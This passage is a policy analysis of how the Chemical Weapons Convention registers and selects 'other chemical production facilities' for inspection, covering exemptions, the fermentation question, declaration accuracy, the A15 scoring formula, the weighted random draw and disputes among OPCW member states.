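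The third site is a refinery that makes 300,000 tonnes of toluene and other hydrocarbons a year. It is exempt because the treaty exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons. If it adds a small unit that makes 10 tonnes of acetone, it loses the exemption and its hydrocarbons count as well. The site would then have to declare more than 10,000 tonnes of DOCs, nearly all of it hydrocarbons that the exemption was meant to leave out. Exempting the hydrocarbons themselves, rather than the whole site, would have avoided this.

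### A fermentation plant and the meaning of "by synthesis"

At a hypothetical fourth site, yeast turns sugar into 50,000 tonnes of ethanol a year. Ethanol is a discrete organic chemical, and the output is far above the 200-tonne threshold. But Part IX applies to chemicals "produced by synthesis", and States Parties do not agree on whether fermentation is synthesis.

The UK government tells companies to declare ethanol made from ethene, a gas that industry gets from oil and natural gas, but not ethanol made by fermentation, although the two are the same chemical. Its guidance excludes anything "produced biologically" from the meaning of discrete organic chemical (DOC). The treaty's own definition of a DOC does not mention how the chemical is made. Fermentation also seems to fit the treaty's definition of production, since yeast makes ethanol through a series of chemical reactions.

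The drafters seem to have given little thought to whether "produced by synthesis" covers biological processes, such as fermentation and the use of enzymes as catalysts. OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, notes that in the late 1980s they concentrated on the processes that states had used to make nerve and blister agents. Companies were already making a substantial number of chemicals biologically by then, and the report estimated that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by volume by 2020. The working group found that States Parties differed in how they interpreted the phrase and in what they did in practice, so a plant could be on the register in one country while an identical plant in another was not.

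The group thought "synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, and the full Advisory Board endorsed this. The wide reading fits the rest of the treaty, which defines toxic chemicals regardless of how they are made. Participants in the workshop that Pearson described had also said in 2002 that the product matters rather than the method.

The wide reading would bring in many plants of no interest. A winery that makes a little over 2.1 million litres of 12 per cent wine a year, for example, produces about 200 tonnes of ethanol. The working group accepted that exemptions might be justified for some plants, such as those making alcoholic drinks and biofuels. It also knew of no advantage in making classical nerve or blister agents biologically, and it expected scaling up a new biological process to remain expensive and slow.

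Its greater concern was toxins, some of which can kill an adult in microgram doses. Biological processes might be an effective way to make enough of one for a weapon. A 200-tonne threshold would not help find a facility doing this, because a dangerous amount could weigh a few kilograms or less. Without exemptions, the wide reading would put large wineries on the register but not a small toxin laboratory.

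The working group recommended that the Secretariat study whether biological plants could be converted to make chemicals of concern. Ease of conversion seems a better basis for deciding which plants to include than the meaning of "synthesis", since the tier covers plants based on what their equipment could make. Governments could leave out most biological plants if fermentation tanks are of little use for making weapons, but should register any types that are easy to convert. According to the OPCW, States Parties were still discussing biological processes in informal consultations in 2024, ten years after the working group reported.

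## Handling the declarations: many plants, few of them relevant

The thresholds and the catch-all tier together put about 5,500 facilities on the OPCW's register. Probably only a minority of them could easily switch to making weapons, and the declarations contain too little information to show which ones.

### The register at the end of 2024

The OPCW's report on its work in 2024 gives the number of facilities and inspections in each tier. The 2025 report was on the Conference's agenda in November 2026, according to TASS. In the table below, the interval is the number of facilities open to inspection divided by the number of inspections in 2024. An inspector-day is one day's work by one inspector.

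| Tier | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Average interval | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years | 11 |

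OCPFs made up 84 per cent of declarable facilities and 88 per cent of those open to inspection. All 80 States Parties with declarable facilities had at least one OCPF, while no schedule covered facilities in more than 37. Some other countries had to declare only national totals for scheduled chemicals.

The inspection threshold exempts half of the Schedule 2 sites from inspection, but only 26 of the 400 Schedule 3 sites and 176 of the OCPFs. Nearly every Schedule 3 site or OCPF that is large enough to declare is therefore also large enough to inspect. As a result, the size of the inspectorate limits OCPF inspections far more than the threshold does.

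At 137 inspections a year, inspectors would visit each OCPF about once every 32 years on average. If every site had the same chance of inspection each year, regardless of past visits, more than a third would still not have been inspected after 32 years. The Secretariat carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic cut the number to about 80. Returning to 241, with the same share going to OCPFs, would shorten the average interval only to about 27 years.

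Each OCPF visit takes fewer inspector-days than any other kind, but there are so many visits that they took up just over half of all inspector-days spent on industry in 2024. Visiting every OCPF within one year would take about 37,000 inspector-days, nearly 17 times what the Secretariat used for all four tiers that year. The Secretariat already reduces travel by combining inspections into one trip, which it did 54 times in 2024.

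How often a facility is inspected depends more on its chemicals than on the facility itself. Daoudi, Hart, Lele and colleagues (2012), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Policy and Planning Aspects*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that Schedule 1 facilities often pose only a small or moderate risk, however dangerous the chemicals. They suggested sorting these facilities into risk categories and visiting some less often. This would free few inspectors for the catch-all tier, because all the Schedule 1 inspections in 2024 used 229 inspector-days, enough for about 27 OCPF visits.

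### How one country's declarations have changed

The United Kingdom publishes its declaration numbers for every year since the treaty entered into force. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 132 organisations declared production of discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) in 1997 and 153 in 1998. The number fell to 111 in 2008, 84 in 2018 and 66 in 2025. Declarations for the three schedules also fell, from 25 in 1998 to 10 in 2025, and by then no British site was declaring Schedule 3 production.

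The catch-all tier supplied 86 per cent of British facility declarations in 1997 and 87 per cent in 2025, although the total had halved. In the United Kingdom, at least, the tier has dominated since the first year, and this must be because of how the treaty sets its thresholds, since the industry was shrinking for most of the period.

The British decline is a poor guide to the world total. Daoudi and colleagues noted in 2012 that chemical manufacturing was spreading to Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Middle East. A plant that closes in England and reopens in Asia stays on the register, but a different, possibly less experienced National Authority must declare it.

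### What makes a plant relevant

A plant is relevant to the treaty if its operators could convert it to weapons production quickly and without poisoning themselves. Three features make this easier: multipurpose equipment, corrosion resistance and containment. Corrosion resistance matters because making some agents involves chemicals that attack ordinary equipment. Containment protects workers from toxic substances, which is why companies that make very potent medicines also need it.

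These features matter most in combination. A urea plant has to withstand corrosion, but its design suits a single high-pressure process, and it would be hard to use for anything else. A small pesticide plant that makes several products in batches may have all three.

Equipment is also becoming smaller. Daoudi and colleagues describe microreactors, which usually run continuously and which users can combine in modules. They could safely make significant quantities of Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals, and inspectors might find this production harder to recognise than production in older kinds of plant.

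The best available figure is a Secretariat estimate, reported by Daoudi and colleagues, that about 10 per cent of DOC facilities were relatively high-risk because of their equipment and the chemicals they make. These include certain pharmaceutical and pesticide plants, whose processes resemble those of past weapons programmes. Many of the other plants that inspectors visit are dedicated to one product.

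Two of the report's four authors had worked in the Secretariat, so they were well placed to know of the estimate, but they do not explain how the Secretariat reached it. The estimate is also at least 14 years old, and it does not mean that the other 90 per cent pose no risk, since "relatively high" only compares OCPFs with each other.

If the share is still 10 per cent, about 440 of the OCPFs now open to inspection are high-risk, nearly twice the number of Schedule 2 sites open to inspection. A random draw of 137 OCPFs would reach about 14 of the 440 in a year, whereas inspectors who knew which plants were high-risk could visit all of them in a little over three years. The Secretariat does better than a random draw because it weights the selection by a relevance score, but it has to calculate that score from the same sparse declarations.

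### Late, incomplete and wrong

Governments must submit declarations for the past year by 31 March. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 69 States Parties with something to declare met the deadline for 2024, while 21 filed late. Belgium was one day late, Indonesia four months and Kuwait 364 days. For 2025, the number that filed on time fell to 66.

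Late filing has little effect on the list of OCPFs. In 2024, governments updated the entries for 99.5 per cent of these plants, all but about 23. The countries that did not update their lists evidently had few plants.

The Secretariat processed 99.8 per cent of industry declarations and notifications within 30 days of receiving them, according to OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025). The verification programme had 71 posts, eight of them in the team that identifies the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Fewer than 70 people can therefore run a register of 5,500 facilities while also working on old chemical weapons and laboratory testing, partly because an OCPF entry is so short.

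Speed does not guarantee accuracy, however. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the declaration include further information. The OPCW does not break down the 108 by tier, so we can't tell whether OCPF declarations are worse than those for the other three tiers. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, but inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for open questions about compliance.

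Three of the 137 OCPFs turned out not to be subject to inspection, because their governments had made errors in their declarations. These visits wasted roughly 25 inspector-days, at about eight each. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 100 sites would be on it by mistake, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

Routine inspections are much less likely to reveal the opposite error, a government's failure to declare a plant, because inspectors visit only declared plants. The published error figures therefore give almost no indication of how many plants are missing from the declarations.

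Trade in scheduled chemicals offers a rare check on what governments report, because the exporting and importing countries both declare the same shipment. In the declarations for 2023, 807 transfers between States Parties exceeded the declaration threshold, and the two countries' reports disagreed for 567 of them, or 70 per cent. Most of these disagreements probably have innocent causes, such as different rules for counting chemicals in mixtures, or shipments that leave in December and arrive in January. Still, they show how unreliable honest declarations can be. Only one country declares an OCPF's tonnage, so an error there can stay on the register until an inspector visits.

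Some governments also lack the legal power to make companies report. Daoudi and colleagues noted that in 2012 only 47 per cent of States Parties had adopted laws and measures covering all the key areas of the treaty, according to figures the countries supplied themselves. Malaysia's ambassador warned that a country without such laws might not know if someone was making chemical weapons on its territory. The gap had not closed by 2025. Of the 24 countries in the UN conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 had comprehensive laws, five had partial ones and five had none, according to the OPCW's background paper for that conference. Two of the five without laws were not States Parties.

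Better software could catch some mistakes before an inspector travels. The Secretariat is replacing the database that stores industry declarations, but at the end of 2024 the project was 40 per cent complete against a target of 60 per cent. The Secretariat had also paused work on a new system for analysing the data because it was short of staff.

### The case for a wide net

Deterrence is one argument for declaring all OCPFs, even if perhaps nine in ten are of limited interest. Daoudi and colleagues describe it as part of the reason for inspecting plants that make no scheduled chemicals. A government that wanted to misuse a civilian plant would have to accept some chance of an inspection, or build a secret plant at greater cost.

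At the 2024 rate, a government that misused one average OCPF for three years would face about a 9 per cent risk of an inspection. It would also have at least 120 hours to clean up before the inspectors arrived, and inspectors used sampling and analysis in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. By itself, a risk this small might deter a government that had much to lose from exposure, but probably not one that was determined to cheat.

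The stronger argument is that the register provides a baseline. Suppose a satellite image shows an unfamiliar chemical plant near a military base. Other governments can ask the Secretariat for the list of declared OCPFs and check whether the plant is on it. If it should be and isn't, they can put a specific question to the host government and may have grounds for a challenge inspection. If it is on the list, they can compare the declared activities with what they see. The list is useful even if inspectors never visit most of the plants, but it has to include the dull ones, because otherwise a plant's absence from it would not be evidence of anything.

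The catch-all tier also spreads the burden of verification across more countries. Without it, routine industry inspections would take place in far fewer than 80 countries, and some States Parties with chemical industries would have no sites to inspect. Governments may accept inspections more readily when their neighbours and competitors are inspected too.

Declarations create work for companies and National Authorities as well as for the Secretariat. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 it obtained 76 facility declarations, while 253 organisations reported smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for the national totals, because the United Kingdom sets no minimum quantity for those reports. Counting small quantities of listed chemicals there involved far more organisations than the catch-all tier did. An OCPF declaration takes little work each year once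 a company knows its tonnage, so the tier's main burden is inspecting plants that turn out to be irrelevant, which depends on how well the Secretariat can choose which plants to inspect.

### Shorter lists or better declarations

Removing harmless plants from the register could reduce wasted visits. Daoudi and colleagues suggest extending the exemptions for hydrocarbons and explosives to sites that make only certain other products, such as urea or methanol, if past inspections show that they have little or no relevance. This would spare their owners some paperwork, but no inspector would routinely visit the exempt plants, so the exemption would have to be limited to processes that operators can't easily convert.

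A higher tonnage threshold would shorten the list too, but remove the wrong plants. If the general threshold rose from 200 to 1,000 tonnes, a plant that makes eight pesticides in batches of 29 tonnes would drop off the register, while a plant making 60,000 tonnes of acetone would stay on it. Versatile plants are often small, so raising the threshold would probably lower the share of declared sites that are relevant.

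The alternative is to ask for more information. Mathews's proposal to declare whether a plant is dedicated or multipurpose would need only one extra box on the form. Another box could record whether the plant has reactors made of corrosion-resistant materials, which a company could check on its equipment list.

A rough calculation shows how much such a question might help. Suppose that 440 of the 4,441 OCPFs open to inspection are high-risk, and that inspectors make 137 visits a year, choosing plants at random within each group. Suppose too that the new question identifies 1,000 plants, including all 440 high-risk ones.

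| Change | High-risk plants visited in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Exempt 1,000 low-risk plants | 18 |
| Ask the question and visit only the 1,000 plants it picks out | 60 |
| Ask the question and keep a third of the visits for the other plants | 40 |

The 1,000 is an invented figure, and a real question would miss some high-risk plants. The real gain would also be smaller because the Secretariat's existing score already helps direct inspections to the riskier plants. But even a crude question would help far more than a large exemption, because removing a thousand harmless plants still leaves thousands more in the draw. The last option is less efficient but preserves deterrence, because if inspectors visited only plants that had ticked the box, a government could avoid inspection by leaving it blank.

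Defining "multipurpose" would cause more trouble than false answers. An inspector can usually see whether a plant is multipurpose, and a false answer would give other States Parties something definite to complain about. But most plants can make more than one product after enough rebuilding, so governments would have to agree on how quickly a plant must be able to switch to count as multipurpose. Without an agreed rule, countries would treat identical plants differently, as they already do with fermentation.

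The Secretariat could also draw on information from outside the declarations. Daoudi and colleagues mention reports from earlier inspections, authoritative public sources and details that governments volunteer. Inspection reports are the most promising, because inspectors have seen the equipment. By 2012, however, inspectors had visited only about a quarter of OCPFs, and a plant may change its equipment after a visit. Public sources would cover more plants, but unevenly, so countries whose companies publish the most might receive more inspections.

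Daoudi and colleagues concluded that small changes to the selection method could achieve little more, and that further improvement would need exemptions, outside information or more detailed declarations. Some States Parties have resisted asking companies for more, and the OCPF declaration remains short. The designers of a compute register would probably find it easier to include a few questions about a facility's capabilities in the first version of the form than to add them once governments were used to a shorter one. For the chemical treaty, the next major opportunity is the 2028 Review Conference, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* names as an occasion to strengthen and update verification.

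## Selecting plants for inspection: the weighted random draw

In 2024 the Secretariat inspected about one in 32 of the OCPFs open to inspection. Each autumn it runs a computerised lottery to choose the next year's sites. Every inspectable site has some chance of being drawn, but the odds are higher for sites whose declarations suggest high relevance and for sites in countries with few inspectable sites.

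### What the treaty requires

Part IX of the Verification Annex, in FAS's copy, requires the Secretariat to select OCPFs at random and to weight the draw by three factors:

- equitable geographical distribution of inspections;
- the information the Secretariat has about each site's characteristics and activities; and
- proposals by States Parties, on a basis that the Conference was to decide in the third year after entry into force.

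Proposals by States Parties have played no part in the draw, because governments never agreed on that basis.

Part IX does not define "equitable". It could mean that every country receives the same number of inspections, or that every plant has the same chance of being inspected. These readings lead to very different results when one country has a single OCPF and another has a thousand. The Secretariat's formula is a compromise between them.

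The treaty also allows no more than two OCPF inspections a year at any one site. A country's yearly total of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in those two tiers, or 20, whichever is lower.

| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Three plus 5 per cent | Most inspections in a year | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 30% |
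| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

The annual limit of 20 inspections takes effect at 340 sites, since 5 per cent of 340 is 17 and the formula adds three. Beyond that point, a country can open more plants without accepting more inspections. In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors would need at least 50 years to see them all, even without repeat visits.

### The draw before 2012

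OCPF inspections began in 2000. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay and Forman, 2015), a slide presentation by two Secretariat staff members, describes the original draw as having two steps. The computer picked a country, with equal odds for each, and then a site within it. If 80 countries were in the draw, a country's only OCPF had a 1 in 80 chance of being picked each time, while OCPFs in a country with 1,000 of them had an average chance of 1 in 80,000 each.

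In 2007 the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, introduced a one-step method that picked a site directly. A site's chance of selection depended on how many sites its country had and on a relevance score called A14, which the Secretariat had developed in 2000. The Secretariat used this method for inspections from 2008 to 2011, with a single pool for all the sites that inspectors had never visited.

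Two ambassadors who led consultations among the member states then recommended focusing inspections more on relevant plants, without asking governments to declare anything more. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) set out the resulting method, which has governed inspections since January 2012. The method changed the relevance score slightly and split the single pool into three. It remains an interim measure until States Parties agree on a permanent one.

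### The A15 score

The revised score is called A15. The Secretariat calculates it for each site as

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

The exponent applies only to N. The five factors are:

- **N**, the number of plants on the site that make discrete organic chemicals. Four plants contribute 4^1.5, which is 8.
- **M**, for the site's total output. It is 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes a year, 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and 1 again for 10,000 tonnes or more.
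- **G**, for the site's main activities. It is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product group code in the declaration.
- **P**, which is 7 if the site has at least one PSF plant and 1 if it has none.
- **A**, which lowers the score after an inspection. It is 1 if inspectors have not visited in the previous ten years. Otherwise it is the number of years since the last visit, divided by ten, so a site last inspected in 2021 would have an A of 0.4 in the draw for 2025.

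Only G differs between A14 and A15. The Secretariat re-sorted the product group codes based on what inspectors had seen at plants. OPCW expected the new score to match those observations better but gave no figure for the improvement. The top value of 7 goes to codes 515, 541, 542 and 591, which cover pharmaceuticals, pesticides and certain groups of complex organic compounds in the United Nations trade classification. Alcohols, dyes, soaps and fertilisers receive 1, and code 516, "other organic chemicals", receives 3.

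The treaty allowed the Conference to decide how to divide inspections between PSF plants and other OCPFs, and left the matter to the Secretariat if the Conference made no decision. In the A15 score, the factor of 7 for P determines this division.

The next table applies the formula to the hypothetical acetone and pesticide plants from earlier and to two larger sites. Inspectors have not visited any of them, so A is 1 for each.

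| Site | N^1.5 | M | G | P | A15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One acetone plant, 60,000 tonnes, code 516 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same acetone plant at 6,000 tonnes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| One pesticide plant, 210 tonnes of one phosphorus compound, code 591 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| The same pesticide plant, eight phosphorus compounds at 29 tonnes each | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Three pesticide plants, 2,000 tonnes in all, at least one a PSF plant | 5.2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 764 |
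| Eleven plants, 60,000 tonnes in all, none a PSF plant, code 516 | 36.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 109 |

The pesticide plant scores 49 if it makes a single product, and the acetone plant scores 3. M drops at high output, so the acetone plant's score would triple if it cut its output from 60,000 to 6,000 tonnes. The OPCW doesn't explain this, but the likely reason is that very large plants are usually dedicated to one product and hard to convert. However, M depends on the output of the whole site, so a site with a dozen versatile plants that together made 12,000 tonnes would also lose two-thirds of its score.

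Other results are harder to defend. The Secretariat's performance reports class a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low. When the pesticide plant makes eight products in a year, its versatility is most evident, yet it falls into the low class because it no longer counts as a PSF plant. Eleven plants making ordinary bulk chemicals reach the high class through their number alone. Without information about equipment, the formula has to use the number of plants as a proxy for what a site could do.

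The score also depends on how the company describes itself. If the single-product pesticide plant declared code 516 instead of 591, its score would fall from 49 to 21. A company might do this by honest mistake, and people outside the plant might not notice before an inspection.

### Three pools for new sites and one for old

Once it has the scores, the Secretariat ranks each country's never-inspected sites. The top third go into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. It then merges the countries' pools into worldwide pools A, B and C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D, including those visited only under another tier, such as a pharmaceutical works inspected for its Schedule 2 chemicals.

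Because sites are ranked within each country, pool A contains each country's most relevant sites rather than the world's. If a country has three uninspected sites scoring 1, 3 and 9, the site scoring 9 goes into pool A. If another country has 900 uninspected sites, 400 of them scoring above 100, only 300 of its sites fit in pool A, so 100 of those 400 go into pool B.

The Secretariat rounds the size of pool A to the nearest whole number, pool B up and pool C down. If a country has only one uninspected site, that site therefore goes into pool B, whatever its score.

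The Director-General decides each year what share of inspections to reserve for pool D. The share was 5 per cent from 2005 to 2011 and 20 per cent in 2015. Of the rest, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. Gülay and Forman report that the budget paid for 169 OCPF inspections in 2015, of which the Secretariat reserved 34 for return visits (pool D). That left 135 for new sites: about 115 from pool A, 13 or 14 from pool B and 7 from pool C.

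The Secretariat arrived at the 85/10/5 split through simulations, and OPCW describes it as a balance between targeting and deterrence. Plants with unremarkable declarations still face a small risk of inspection because pools B and C receive a few visits. Together these two pools hold about twice as many sites as pool A but receive less than a fifth as many visits.

### How a country earns points

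The software fills each pool's quota one draw at a time. Each country first earns geographical points for the number of sites it has in the pool, n:

geographical points = 1 + ½√n

| Sites in the pool | Geographical points | Points per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 900 | 16 | 0.018 |

A country with 900 sites has 225 times as many as a country with four, but earns only eight times as many points. If points rose in proportion to sites, large countries would receive nearly all the inspections. The square root reduces their share while still letting them receive more than small countries. The drawback is that a site in the small country earns 28 times as many points as one in the large country.

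A country earns technical points in the same way, except that the sum of its sites' A15 scores replaces the number of sites:

technical points = 1 + ½√(sum of A15 scores)

The software calculates each country's share of all the geographical points in the pool and its share of all the technical points. The average of the two shares is the chance that the next site drawn will be in that country. The software then divides this chance among the country's sites, splitting the geographical half equally and the technical half in proportion to each site's score.

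Suppose a pool contains only two countries. The small one has four sites, each scoring 9. The large one has 900 sites with an average score of 100, totaling 90,000.

| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical points | 2 | 16 |
| Share of geographical points | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Technical points | 4 | 151 |
| Share of technical points | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Chance of the next draw | 6.8% | 93.2% |

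The small country has 0.4 per cent of the sites and 6.8 per cent of the chance. At the level of single sites, the difference is starker:

| Site | A15 | Chance in one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Any site in the small country | 9 | 1.71% |
| A site in the large country | 10 | 0.05% |
| A site in the large country | 100 | 0.10% |
| A site in the large country | 1,000 | 0.59% |

Within the large country, a site scoring 1,000 has about eleven times the chance of being drawn as a site scoring 10. But each low-relevance site in the small country is nearly three times as likely to be drawn as the large country's site scoring 1,000. A real pool has dozens of countries, so the numbers would differ, but the formula would still tend to favor sites in small countries.

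According to Gülay and Forman, staff check the data, run several simulations and correct any errors before the official draw. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program. A site whose government declares it late may miss the draw. The data are also fairly old by the time inspections take place. For 2021 inspections, for example, the Secretariat used declarations as they stood on 28 October 2020, which described production in 2019.

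### Results since 2019

In 2011 the Secretariat's simulations suggested that 54 per cent of inspections under the new method would go to sites scoring 100 or more. The actual share in 2021 was 37 per cent, according to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022). These sites made up 22 per cent of the inspectable total, so the method did favour them, but much less than its designers had expected.

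Three other reports have the same title: OPCW (2020) covers 2019, OPCW (2021) covers 2020 and OPCW (2023) covers 2022. OPCW (2023) appears to be the most recent one available to the public.

| Year of inspection | High-scoring share of inspectable sites | High-scoring share of inspections | Countries due an OCPF inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 37 |
| 2020 | 22% | 33% | 46 |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% | 40 |
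| 2022 | 22% | 40% | 41 |

The figures from 2020 onwards are for planned inspections. Because of the pandemic, the Secretariat could carry out only 55 of the 169 inspections planned for 2020 and 38 of the 162 planned for 2021, so it assessed the selection method using the sites it had drawn. For 2022 it had money for only 110 inspections but again based its analysis on a list of 162.

If the 2021 shares still applied to the 137 inspections of 2024, inspectors would reach a high-scoring OCPF about once in 19 years on average and any other OCPF about once in 40. This improves on an unweighted draw, which would take 32 years for both, but 19 years is still a long time for a versatile plant to go uninspected.

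Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the split into pools. Roughly 70 per cent of inspections are at pool A sites, and once a site is in pool A, its score makes little difference:

| Year | Low-scoring share of pool A sites | Low-scoring share of pool A inspections | High-scoring share of pool A sites | High-scoring share of pool A inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 35% |
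| 2020 | 16% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 2021 | 14% | 24% | 34% | 38% |
| 2022 | 14% | 25% | 37% | 42% |

In each of the four years, low-scoring sites received around twice their proportional share of pool A inspections. A draw that ignored the scores would have selected them less often. High-scoring sites received slightly more than their share in 2021 and 2022, while medium-scoring sites received less.

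### Why the score does so little within a pool

The reports don't fully explain this weakness, but the formula suggests a cause. Low-scoring sites can enter pool A only from countries where they count among the top third. Many of these countries probably have few uninspected sites, so each site has high odds because of the square root and the extra point that every country receives. High-scoring sites are probably more common in countries with large chemical industries, where they share the country's points with hundreds of others, so the geographical rule counteracts the advantage of their higher scores.

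The national cap works in the same direction. When the software draws more sites in a country than the cap allows, the Secretariat gives the surplus inspections to other countries in the order of the draw. For 2021, the correlation between the number of inspectable sites in a country and the number drawn there was 0.95, but it fell to 0.79 after the Secretariat applied the cap. Countries in the OPCW's Asian group had 59 per cent of inspectable sites that year but 47 per cent of planned inspections.

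The square root and the cap were both already part of the method in 2011, however, so they cannot explain why the result fell so far short of 54 per cent. Either the mix of sites must have changed or the simulations must have overestimated the result. OPCW's report on 2019 gave one reason, which was that inspectors had been visiting high-relevance sites first, so fewer of them were left among the uninspected sites. In 2021 only 34 per cent of pool A scored 100 or more. The draw within the pool would have had to favour high scores strongly to reach 54 per cent.

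Return visits may also make the result look worse than it is. A site that scored 300 before its first inspection scores only 90 three years later because of factor A, so it counts as medium relevance even though the plant has not changed. Return visits were forecast in 2011 to be 15 per cent of inspections, but they made up 20 per cent of the plan for 2020 and 17 per cent of the plan for 2021.

In its report on 2019, the Secretariat concluded that the method only "partially achieves" its goal of better targeting, and it recommended improvements. A year later it concluded that the method did achieve the goal, but still advised that the probability calculation "should be optimised". The reports on 2021 and 2022 omit that advice but repeat the finding that led to it, that scores have little effect within a pool.

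Paragraph 17 of the report on 2021 states that the method selected relatively more low-scoring OCPFs and relatively fewer high-scoring ones, but paragraph 20 states the opposite. Both claims could be true if paragraph 17 compared the inspections with the Secretariat's forecast and paragraph 20 compared them with the full list of inspectable sites, but neither paragraph specifies a comparison. The same two claims appear in all four reports. The figures support paragraph 20 when the comparison is with the full list.

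### Relevance against geographical spread

The Secretariat could easily make the score count for more by ranking all uninspected sites on one worldwide list, or by giving the technical half of the formula more weight than the geographical half. Either change would concentrate inspections in countries with many high-scoring plants.

This would conflict with guidelines that the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body between Conferences, adopted in October 2011. As Gülay and Forman summarise them, at least half, and if possible 60 per cent, of the countries with inspectable industrial facilities should receive an inspection each year. No country should go much longer than eight years without one, and facilities that have never been inspected should take priority. The guidelines count inspections under all four tiers, but most of those inspections are of OCPFs.

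The method has met the lower target more reliably than the higher one. It reached 52 per cent of countries in 2019 and was due to reach 61 per cent in 2020, 56 per cent in 2021 and 53 per cent in 2022. The rise in 2020 followed changes the Secretariat made to the method in 2019, after the number of countries receiving OCPF inspections had been falling for three years. The OPCW predicted at the time that the improvement would probably not last, and the figures did fall in each of the next two years.

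The 2019 changes also addressed a complaint from some governments that inspectors were returning to the same plants too soon. Factor A was supposed to prevent this, but it reduces only the technical half of a site's chance of being selected. A site inspected last year keeps its full share of the geographical half, which in a small country may be most of its chance. After the changes, the average gap between visits to the same site grew considerably, though a quick return is still possible. Planned return visits fell from 34 for 2020 to 16 for 2022.

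Chance still plays a large part in how many inspections a country receives. Countries that had declared between 105 and 160 sites were due between five and ten OCPF inspections in 2021, and between two and nine in 2022. A government at the upper end of the range might feel unfairly treated, but it can't easily accuse the Secretariat of singling it out, because the formula is public and a computer selects the sites.

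### When the new sites run out

The three pools work only while there are never-inspected sites to put in them. By 2022, about three-quarters of the 79 countries with inspectable OCPFs had few or no such sites left, and OPCW expected another 15 countries to run out within a few years. Four or five countries would then have nearly all the remaining sites. The country with the most had up to about 350 in each pool, or roughly 1,000 in total.

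The national cap of 20 inspections a year prevents inspectors from concentrating on these five countries. Together the countries can receive at most 100 a year, and Schedule 3 inspections use up some of those. If the Secretariat continues to inspect 137 OCPFs a year, at least 37 of the inspections will have to be elsewhere, mostly as return visits. The sites for return visits come from pool D, which is not divided into thirds, so the division that has done most to direct inspectors to relevant plants will apply to fewer of their visits.

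For sites in pool D, the Secretariat could draw on its earlier inspection reports, but the A15 formula takes only the date of the last inspection from them. A site where inspectors found a single-purpose urea plant could have the same score in the next draw as one where they found corrosion-resistant multipurpose reactors, if the sites' declarations were alike and the visits took place in the same year. The treaty would allow the Secretariat to take this difference into account, because the weighting factor covers all the information the Secretariat has about a site's characteristics and activities.

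## Agreeing on the selection: the dispute among OPCW member states

The Secretariat runs the draw that selects OCPFs for inspection, but the treaty left part of the draw's design to the States Parties. Since the 1990s they have argued about which tier should receive the most inspections, how to share inspections between countries, and whether one government may propose plants in another for inspection. They have agreed on little of this, and since 2008 the Secretariat has selected OCPFs using methods it labels interim.

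### The decision the Conference never took

The draw leaves out one weighting factor, proposals by States Parties. A government would propose plants for inspection, which would raise those plants' chance of selection. The Conference was to decide the basis for such proposals in the third year after entry into force, between April 1999 and April 2000. The treaty's only guidance was that the basis might be regional. The Conference did not agree on a basis, and OCPF inspections began in 2000 without this factor.

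The treaty had fallback rules, in case governments disagreed, for when OCPF inspections would start and who would divide them between PSF plants and other OCPFs. It had no fallback for state proposals, so opponents could keep them out of the draw by withholding agreement. The drafters of a compute register could avoid this by setting a default rule for every decision they postpone, in case members never agree.

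States Parties hold a conference about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The first, in 2003, was a poor setting for them to discuss naming each other's factories. Oliver Meier recalls in the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) that the United States angered other delegations there by asserting that more than a dozen countries had chemical weapons or were pursuing them. It raised specific concerns about Iran and Sudan, both States Parties.

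### The interim methods of 2007 and 2011

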